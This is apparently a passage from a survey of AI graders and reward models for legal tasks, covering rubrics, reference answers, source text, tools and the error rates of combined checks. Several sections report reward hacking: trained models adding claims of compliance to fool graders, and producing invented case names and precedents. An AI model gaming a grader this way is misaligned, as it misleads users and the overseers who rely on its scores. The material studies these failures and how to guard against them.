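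All 12 case names that the program found passed its check, which required only that each party's name have at least three letters. One, "Boxx v. Long", appeared five times, and Sahoo and Shenk suspect that it is a memorised pattern. Another, "Shoe v. Washington", is probably a shortened form of the real case *International Shoe v. Washington*. The share of invented citations remains unknown without a search of a case database.

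The experiment used one model, one set of weights and one training run. A larger limitation is that Sahoo and Shenk wrote the reward by hand. A learned reward model may also favour length, but it responds to other features too. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when a reward depends only on surface features, but not how often learned reward models favour such features.

### A learned grader that rewarded claims of compliance

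Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, report a similar failure with a learned grader, Rubric-ARM-8B, which writes a rubric for each prompt and then compares two responses against it. They used it to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general chat model, with DPO and with GRPO. For DPO, the grader picked the best and worst of eight responses to each prompt, and the model learned from those pairs. For GRPO, the grader scored new responses throughout training, which gave the model more opportunity to exploit the grader's errors.

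| Test | Starting model | Trained with DPO | Trained with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Hard | 52.9 | 53.5 | 62.0 |
| Arena Hard, adjusted for style | 53.1 | 53.4 | 55.6 |
| IFEval, strict | 72.1 | 73.9 | 63.4 |
| IFEval, lenient | 74.5 | 79.5 | 75.4 |
| MulDimIF | 51.7 | 54.4 | 39.3 |
| IFBench | 33.7 | 34.0 | 35.4 |

The last four rows show whether responses follow explicit instructions, such as a word limit. GRPO raised the Arena Hard score by 9.1 points, but by only 2.5 after the adjustment for style. Instruction following got worse on two of the three benchmarks. DPO with the same grader improved every score in the table, so the harm from the grader's errors showed up only under GRPO.

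After GRPO, the model also claimed more often to have followed its instructions. On IFEval, 56 of its 541 responses ended with an explicit claim of compliance, compared with 1 for the starting model. On MulDimIF, 228 of 1,200 responses contained such a claim, compared with 14. Liu and Wang do not count how many of these claims were false.

The lenient version of IFEval also tests each response without its first line, last line and emphasis marks. The model did slightly better on this version than before training, which suggests that many of its failures on the strict version came from text it had added around an acceptable answer. For example, a response that must be entirely in capitals fails if it ends with "This response meets all the requirements" in ordinary type. The model broke 63% of the capitalisation rules in MulDimIF, up from 4%.

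This doesn't happen with every rubric-based grader. A model trained by GRPO with Rubric-RM-8B, another grader of the same size, made only one such claim on IFEval but 47 on MulDimIF. Rubric-RM-8B is less accurate than the other grader on preference benchmarks, averaging 63.9% against 66.3%, but the model trained with it followed instructions better. Liu and Wang trained each model only once, so chance may account for part of the difference. Models trained with Liu and Wang's own grader, which can check a word count by running a program, made at most two such claims on IFEval.

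Other researchers have seen the same behaviour. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an earlier report by He and others that models wrote long self-evaluations to fool a grader. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists self-certification among the biases of AI judges, along with a preference for long answers.

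*OPD Before RL* (2026) estimates how much claiming to satisfy the rubric can add to a response's score. During training, a model made this claim increasingly often, even in responses that left out a required derivation or explanation. The researchers flagged these responses by searching for key phrases, then had an AI judge regrade them. The judge was told to give no credit for claims alone and to quote evidence for each criterion. The score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Requiring quotations could also lower the scores of honest responses, so the claims may not account for the whole drop.

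These experiments concern compliance with a user's instructions, not with the law, but contracts often contain similar claims of legal compliance. A payroll contract can declare that it "complies with Article 28 of the GDPR" and still lack the required right of audit. If a grader gives credit for the declaration, training against it could teach a model to write the declaration and omit the audit clause, though none of these studies tests this.

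### Gains and failures on legal tasks

Reinforcement learning can improve legal answers when the reward measures more than appearance. In *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?*, Akarajaradwong, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues (2025) trained three seven-billion-parameter models to answer questions from supplied sections of Thai law. One part of the reward compared the cited sections with the correct ones, and another compared the answer with a reference answer, using either a measure of similarity in meaning or an AI judge. On new questions about commercial law, all three models improved in their citations and in how much of the reference answer they covered.

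The gains were less consistent on tax rulings, which the training data did not include. Citations improved for the two models that had extra training on Thai text but got worse for the third. On commercial law, answers more similar to the reference tended to be better, but on tax rulings similarity had almost no relation to quality. A reward can therefore stop tracking quality on a new kind of legal question even when it uses a correct reference answer.

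*ReGal* (Nigam, Tyagi and colleagues, 2025) reports worse results from Indian court cases. The researchers first trained Llama-2-7B on human-written explanations and summaries, then applied PPO. In one task the model predicted the verdict and explained it, and a classifier rewarded a correct prediction. After PPO, the single-word overlap (ROUGE-1) between the model's explanations and those written by experts fell from 0.50 to 0.19 in one comparison and from 0.42 to 0.30 in another. Some outputs imitated legal style but contained invented principles, precedents or facts.

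The reward may explain this, because it depended only on the verdict, so inventing a precedent was not penalised. The published results measure the text of the explanations but not how often the verdict was right, so PPO may still have improved the verdicts. In the second task, summarising judgments, the reward was based largely on word overlap with a reference summary, yet overlap fell slightly, from 0.44 to 0.41. A model that had exploited this reward should have scored higher, so the fall points to a different problem. Poor training settings or an unsuitable starting model could explain it, and Nigam and colleagues list both among eight possible causes.

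The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute their results to the reward alone.

| | Akarajaradwong and colleagues | Nigam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Correct citations and agreement with a reference answer | Correct verdict, or overlap with a reference summary |
| Starting model | Three models based on Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B |
| Algorithm | GRPO | PPO |
| Input | A question and retrieved sections of law | A court judgment, often thousands of words long |
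| Measure of success | Much the same qualities as the reward | Similarity to expert text |

Experiments that change only the reward are more informative. When Nigam and colleagues replaced their classifier with one they had not trained on the verdict task, the outputs got worse. Akarajaradwong and colleagues varied the reward for one of their models, OpenThaiGPT1.5-7B, and tested it on commercial law. They measured citation F1, coverage and consistency. Citation F1 combines the share of cited sections that are correct with the share of correct sections that are cited. Coverage measures how much of the reference answer a response includes, and consistency measures how often responses avoid contradicting that answer.

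| Reward used in training | Citation F1 | Coverage | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.430 | 0.556 | 0.823 |
| Citations only | 0.670 | 0.548 | 0.804 |
| Citations and similarity to the reference answer | 0.702 | 0.721 | 0.855 |
| Citations and an AI judge's comparison with the reference answer | 0.720 | 0.668 | 0.871 |

Rewarding citations alone made the citations much better and the answers slightly worse, even though the reward checked every citation against the correct law. Adding a reward for the answer improved both. A verified reward can therefore fail if it covers only part of what the user needs. For the payroll contract, a reward for citing Article 28 correctly would not ensure that the contract contains the terms the article requires.

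## What a grader gains from a reference answer, a rubric, the source text or a tool

A user can often make a grader more accurate without retraining it by giving it a reference answer, a rubric, the source text or a tool. Each of these removes some errors and leaves others.

| Addition | What the grader receives | Error it can remove | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | An authoritative answer to compare with | Not knowing the right result | Faults that the reference doesn't cover, and good answers that differ from it |
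| Rubric | A list of criteria | Letting strengths hide an omission | Missing or vague criteria |
| Source text | The contract, statute or passages that an answer relies on | Accepting claims that the text doesn't support | A wrong or incomplete source |
| Tool | The result of a program or database search | Miscounting and bad arithmetic, and with a database, invented citations | Anything that needs legal judgement |

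### Reference answers

Huang and colleagues tested seven AI judges on LegalRewardBench with and without the reference answer in the prompt.

| AI judge | All pairs | All pairs, with reference | Writing | Writing, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.85% | 91.81% | 82.66% | 85.48% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 80.65% | 83.43% | 71.77% | 66.53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.54% | 88.73% | 77.42% | 83.47% |
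| Qwen3-14B | 77.84% | 86.14% | 75.40% | 78.23% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.69% | 82.26% | 70.56% | 69.01% |
| GPT-4o | 74.61% | 79.30% | 68.55% | 65.32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.78% | 71.11% | 69.76% | 69.35% |

Every judge improved overall with the reference. Qwen3-14B with the reference did almost as well as Claude Opus 4.7 without it. Qwen3-8B gained 6.6 points, twice as much as from fine-tuning on 39,000 legal pairs.

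The average gain was 8.7 points on knowledge tasks, 8.0 on decisions and 7.6 on understanding, but only 2.6 on analysis and 0.2 on writing. A reference helps with decisions because the judge can compare the responses with it instead of predicting the answer itself. For example, if two responses predict prison sentences of 20 and 30 months and the reference gives 18, the judge only has to see which number is closer.

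These gains probably overstate how much a reference would help elsewhere, because the same reference answers shaped the rubrics behind the benchmark's labels. The test therefore measures how well a judge uses a reference that is correct by definition. It doesn't include outdated references, which would make a judge reject correct answers. A judge can also fail to use a good reference. In the Polish exam, GPT-4o missed serious legal errors despite having the correct analysis in its prompt.

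Legal drafting differs from the other tasks because many different drafts can be good. A prison sentence has one reference value, but two lawyers could organise an indictment differently and both do it well. A judge that compares drafts with a reference may reward those that resemble it in structure and wording, which is a poor guide to quality. The reference also lengthens prompts that are already very long. Huang and colleagues didn't test either explanation. With only 124 writing pairs, chance could account for any single change in that column, including the five-point fall for Kimi-K2.5. The evidence that drafting differs is that the average across the seven judges barely moved.

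To grade the payroll contract, a judge could use the company's own approved template as a reference. But a supplier's contract may meet Article 28 in different words, and the judge might mark it down for that. A reference is more useful for a narrow question, such as which clause gives the client a right to audit.

### Rubrics written by experts and by models

One exam question in LegalRewardBench asks what a government bureau should do if a company doesn't pay a fine of 70,000 yuan. The expert rubric has three criteria:

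- The bureau must send a written demand that gives the amount, the method of payment and the deadline.
- It must add 3% of the fine for each day of delay, up to the amount of the original fine.
- It can't collect the money itself, so it must apply to a court within three months after the time for a legal challenge runs out.

The preferred response gives the 3% rate and the cap. The rejected response has three tidy steps, but describes the daily charge only as generally limited to "a specified proportion" of the fine. A judge that looked for clarity and completeness could easily choose the rejected one.

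Huang and colleagues had five AI judges write a brief rubric for each question before comparing the responses. Accuracy rose by 1.3 points for GPT-4o, 0.4 for Qwen3-14B and 0.2 for GPT-5.2, and fell by 0.9 for Claude Opus 4.7. Kimi-K2.5's accuracy fell from 80.65% to 71.83% overall, and from 72% to 53% on writing. The cause of that drop is unknown, but it may be the 4,096-token limit on most judges' output, which a model that reasons at length could exceed if it also has to write a rubric.

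Huang and colleagues suggest that models write generic rubrics, while experts write rubrics for the specific task. The expert rubric also contains the 3% rate, so it works partly as a reference answer, whereas a rubric that the judge writes for itself contains only what the judge already knew. But Huang and colleagues used the expert rubrics only to produce labels and never gave them to a judge, so they did not measure how much an expert rubric would help a judge on these questions.

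A model-written rubric can also omit a requirement because of how the model was trained. Many such models learn from rubrics that contrast a good response with a bad one. Liu and Wang point out that this can overlook requirements that every response meets or every response violates. For example, if two draft payroll contracts both lack a right of audit, comparing them won't suggest a criterion about audits. Liu and Wang's own grader, ReVeR, avoids this by writing the rubric from the instruction before it sees any response. But when they trained its rubric writer further to predict preferences, its accuracy on preference pairs rose while its agreement with expert rubrics fell. A company should therefore have a lawyer compare a model's rubric with the regulation, even if the rubric does well on preference pairs.

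### Judging an answer point by point

A grader can divide the answer into parts, as a rubric does with the standard. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) describe such a method, developed at Amazon Web Services and the contract-review company Robin AI. They first asked four lawyers how they review an answer. The lawyers generally compared the answer with the contract one statement at a time, then looked for omissions.

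LeMAJ gives an AI judge the contract, the question and the answer. The judge splits the answer into self-contained statements, called legal data points, and tags each one as correct, incorrect or irrelevant. It then adds any important point that the answer omitted and tags it as missing. Simple formulas turn the counts into scores:

- correctness = correct / (correct + incorrect)
- precision = correct / (correct + irrelevant)
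- recall = correct / (correct + missing)
- relevance = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In one example, the judge grades an answer to a question about payment terms. It finds two correct points, such as the 45-day limit for paying invoices, and one irrelevant point. It also notes that the answer omits the supplier's right to suspend its services if the client doesn't pay. The answer scores 100% for correctness and 67% for precision, recall and relevance.

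Enguehard and colleagues compared these scores with lawyers' ratings on two datasets, one from Robin AI and one of 170 answers about contracts in LegalBench. The table shows how the scores correlated with the lawyers' ratings.

| Method | Correctness, Robin AI | Correctness, LegalBench | Relevance, Robin AI | Relevance, LegalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeMAJ | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Off-the-shelf AI judge | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
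| Best measure of similarity to a reference | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

LeMAJ is ahead in every column, but most of its correlations are still low. The 0.70 comes from a dataset to which the researchers added 20 deliberately wrong or partly wrong answers, and such errors may be easier to find than natural ones. LeMAJ's correctness score fell in the same band as the lawyers' for 95% of the Robin AI answers, but a judge that approved everything would have done nearly as well, because more than 90% of the answers were fully correct. The off-the-shelf judge had only a few lines of instructions on correctness, so part of LeMAJ's lead may come from more careful prompting.

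Dividing the answer helped human reviewers too. Two lawyers agreed on correctness 77% of the time when they rated 150 answers on a five-point scale, and 88% when they tagged LeMAJ's data points instead. Agreement on relevance hardly changed, at 53% and 54%. Lawyers can check a statement against the contract clause, but they differ on what a client needs to know.

The judge was often too lenient. Enguehard and colleagues reviewed 212 tagging errors and attributed 90 to the judge accepting too little detail, and another 34 to the judge and the lawyers splitting the answer differently. They also fine-tuned a smaller model, Haiku, to do the same job more cheaply. Its tags matched the lawyers' about 82% of the time, but it missed the most serious errors. The lawyers had tagged 24 of their 2,144 points as incorrect, while the fine-tuned Haiku tagged none of its 2,045 that way.

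Point-by-point grading can also miss problems that arise from how the points interact. Suppose the payroll contract has a complete audit clause covering "personal data", but defines that term to exclude staff records. A judge that checks the clause and the definition separately may approve both. One lawyer whom Enguehard and colleagues interviewed made the related point that a reviewer has to consider how provisions and definitions affect one another.

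### What twenty checks cost

If a grader makes 20 independent checks, each 95% accurate, the chance that all are correct is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Whether this matters depends on how the user combines the checks.

Averaging them makes errors less important. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, use a weighted average of criterion scores as the reward for training a model. If the criteria have equal weights and independent errors of the same size, the error in the average shrinks with the square root of their number, so with 20 criteria it is 22% of the error in one. With unequal weights, the number of criteria that counts is

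effective number = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

If one criterion carries half of the weight and the other 19 share the rest, the effective number of criteria is only 3.8. Bhattarai and colleagues note that systematic errors, which affect many criteria in the same way, don't average out at all.

An average suits their purpose of rewarding partly correct answers to scientific questions. The model they trained earned 71.7% of the available marks on new questions and improved on four reasoning benchmarks built from other material. For compliance, an average again lets merits offset defects, so a contract that meets 19 of 20 requirements scores 95% even though it doesn't comply.

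Requiring every check to pass solves that problem but creates many false alarms. Suppose the payroll contract needs 20 terms and each check is 95% accurate, whether or not the term is present. The grader will wrongly flag at least one term in 64% of fully compliant contracts. It will also flag 98% of contracts that lack one term, although sometimes only for the wrong term. If 100 of 1,000 contracts lack a term and the rest comply, the grader will flag about 675, of which only 15% lack a term. To pass 95% of compliant contracts, each check would have to be 99.7% accurate.

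Real errors are rarely independent. If a bad scan makes all 20 checks on a contract fail together, the share of contracts with no error could be as high as 95%, rather than 36%. Repeating each check three times and taking the majority verdict would raise the 36% to 86% only if the repeated verdicts were independent, but the same model tends to repeat its mistake on the same clause.

The false alarms are at least quick to dismiss. A compliant contract gets one false flag on average. Unlike a single overall score, each flag names a term, so a lawyer can check one clause without rereading the contract.

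### Source text and the choice to abstain

A grader given the relevant statute or passages can check whether they support an answer, even if it hasn't learned the law. It also has to detect when they don't contain the answer, because a response that says so is then better than a confident guess.

General reward models can be very bad at judging responses against a source text. Franzone and colleagues tested several graders on ContextualJudgeBench, a set of general preference pairs with supplied passages. An older Skywork reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, was right on 46% of all pairs. When the passages didn't contain the answer, it chose the abstaining response only 2% of the time. Supplying a source text doesn't help much if the grader has learned from people's preferences to favor responses that give an answer.

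LRB tests the same abilities on legal text. Franzone and colleagues started from Legal RAG Bench, which has 100 expert-written questions about the Victorian Criminal Charge Book (a guide for judges) and 4,876 passages from it. For each question, they built six sets of ten passages. Three sets made the question answerable by including the supporting passage with nine distractors. The other three made it unanswerable, with ten distractors and nothing from the section of the book that covers the topic. They chose the distractors at random, by shared keywords or by similarity of meaning.

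Four language models then answered each question from each set, which gave 2,400 responses. The models abstained correctly 95% of the time when the distractors were random, but only 74% when the distractors shared keywords or meaning with the question. Abstaining correctly is therefore harder when passages look relevant but don't settle the question, and a search of a legal database will return many such passages.

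An AI judge, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled the responses. Applying the criteria in the fixed order described earlier turned these labels into preference pairs. The table shows which criterion decided each pair.

| First difference between the responses | All pairs | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One answers and one abstains, passages sufficient | 610 | 91 |
| One abstains and one answers, passages insufficient | 347 | 47 |
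| Support from the passages | 169 | 12 |
| Correctness | 56 | 4 |
| Completeness | 38 | 2 |
| Total | 1,220 | 156 |

In 138 of LRB's 156 test pairs, the only question is whether to answer, so LRB mainly tests abstention and can't measure how well a grader recognises a wrong or incomplete legal conclusion.

The labels are also uncertain because no lawyer checked them. Three other AI judges labelled the same responses, and in 92% of the pairs the same response still came out better. The judges agreed almost perfectly on whether a response had abstained, but much less on whether the passages supported the response (a kappa of 0.38). AI judges can share a mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right.

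### The length imbalance in LRB

Abstentions in LRB are much shorter than answers. Preferred answers averaged 94 tokens and rejected abstentions 11 when the passages contained the answer, while preferred abstentions averaged 12 and rejected answers 104 when they didn't. Franzone and colleagues trained their graders with DPO, which adds up log-probabilities over the tokens in a response. Raising the log-probability of every token by 0.1 raises the total for a 94-token answer by 9.4, but for an 11-token abstention by only 1.1. Training can therefore separate the two with a tiny change per token. LRB averages a grader's score over tokens, so a change that small may not alter the ranking.

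To correct the imbalance, Ministral-8B rewrote the short responses. It replaced preferred abstentions with refusals of two or three sentences that explain what is missing, and rejected abstentions with confident answers written without the passages. The table shows accuracy on 280 validation and test pairs after training on different data. The general pairs come from ContextualJudgeBench.

| Training pairs | Gemma 2-2B | Ministral-8B |
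|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8% | 59.3% |
| General | 66.4% | 67.6% |
| Original LRB | 63.6% | 61.9% |
| General and original LRB | 65.7% | 66.0% |
| Length-balanced LRB | 81.1% | 81.8% |
| General and length-balanced LRB | 81.4% | 84.9% |

The original legal pairs helped less than general pairs with no legal content. After the correction, the best combination raised Ministral-8B by 25.6 points.

However, the gain is hard to interpret because Franzone and colleagues rewrote the evaluation pairs in the same way as the training pairs. Many pairs that used to compare an answer with an abstention now compare an answer based on the passages with a rejected answer that ignores them. They also instructed Ministral-8B not to cite the passages in those rejected answers, so a grader could do well by favouring any response that mentions "the provided context".

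Results on ContextualJudgeBench, whose test pairs were not rewritten, are less encouraging. Training on general and LRB pairs raised Ministral-8B's accuracy from 56.8% to 73.7% with the original legal pairs and to 72.7% with the length-balanced ones. Training on context clearly helped, but the length correction added nothing. Even the grader trained on length-balanced pairs was right on only about half of the completeness pairs, where the worse response omits something important, as a non-compliant contract typically does.

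The clearest evidence from outside Victoria is the American housing test described earlier, where Ministral-8B's overall accuracy rose from 54.2% to 70.4%. Each of the 500 questions came with the right extract from the statute, so the test doesn't show whether the grader would notice a wrong or repealed one. The two Qwen models gained far less, so the result may depend on the starting model.

According to Franzone and colleagues, *RAGferee* (Coman and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models trained to take account of supplied passages beat general-purpose judges at grading answers based on such passages. This supports the more general conclusion and fits the 8.3 points that Ministral-8B gained on LRB from general pairs alone. A developer without legal preference data could therefore start with general pairs of this kind.

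### Criteria that a program can settle

Language models are unreliable at counting words or adding up sums by reading, and a program does both exactly. ReVeR, the grader that Liu and Wang built from two models of four billion parameters each, combines the two kinds of check. It works in four steps:

1. The first model reads the instruction and writes a rubric. It marks each criterion as a hard rule, which a response must meet, or a principle, which a response can meet to some degree.
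2. The second model reads the rubric and one response, and decides which criteria a program can settle.
3. It writes a Python program for those criteria, runs it and reads the output. If the program fails, it can try again, up to three programs in all.
4. It gives each hard rule 0 or 1 and each principle a score from 0 to 100. A hard rule with too little evidence gets 0.

The final score is

number of hard rules met + (sum of principle scores) / (101 × number of principles).

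The second term is always below 1, so good style can't make up for a broken hard rule. If a contract must meet ten hard rules, one that breaks a single rule scores at most 9.99 however well it is written, while a clumsy one that meets them all scores at least 10. The number of hard rules can therefore serve as the pass mark. The scores and the pass mark both depend on a correct rubric and correct verdicts, and the 20-check problem still applies to the hard rules.

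Liu and Wang trained a grader, ReVeR, on rubrics and verdicts that a larger model wrote without seeing the preference labels. They discarded the 27% of cases in which the larger model's verdict was invalid, tied or contrary to the label. ReVeR did better on average than rubric-based graders twice its size, most clearly on instruction following, where programs are most useful. But the discarded cases may include some where the rubric was right and the preference wrong, so human taste still influences what the grader learns.

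ReVeR uses programs only for criteria that depend on the text of the response alone. Many legal criteria need something else.

| Legal criterion | What a program needs | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| A penalty is calculated correctly | The amounts and the legal rate | Whether the penalty applies |
| A cited case or article exists | A complete legal database | Whether it supports the argument |
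| An appeal met its deadline | The dates, the time limit and a calendar of holidays | Which event started the clock |
| A contract gives a right of audit | – | Whether the wording gives the client a usable right |
| Security is appropriate to the risk | – | The whole question |

The unpaid fine in the exam question is an example of the first kind. At 3% a day, a fine of 70,000 yuan adds 2,100 yuan for each day of delay, and the extra charge reaches its cap on the 34th day. A program can check this arithmetic immediately, but it has to be given the 3% rate.

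Checking that a citation exists requires a search outside the response, unlike the format check that Sahoo and Shenk used. A database search can catch an invented case, but it can't show whether a real case supports the argument.

Working out a deadline requires reading dates and calculating with them. The Polish study used a language model for the reading and ordinary code for the calculation. The code makes no arithmetic mistakes, but it can't detect a misread date. If the model reads each date correctly 98% of the time and a calculation needs two dates, about 4% of calculations will start from at least one wrong date.

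Tools therefore help most by reducing the number of checks that depend on a model's judgement. If programs could settle 12 of the 20 checks on a payroll contract without error, the chance that all 20 are right would rise from 36% to 66%.
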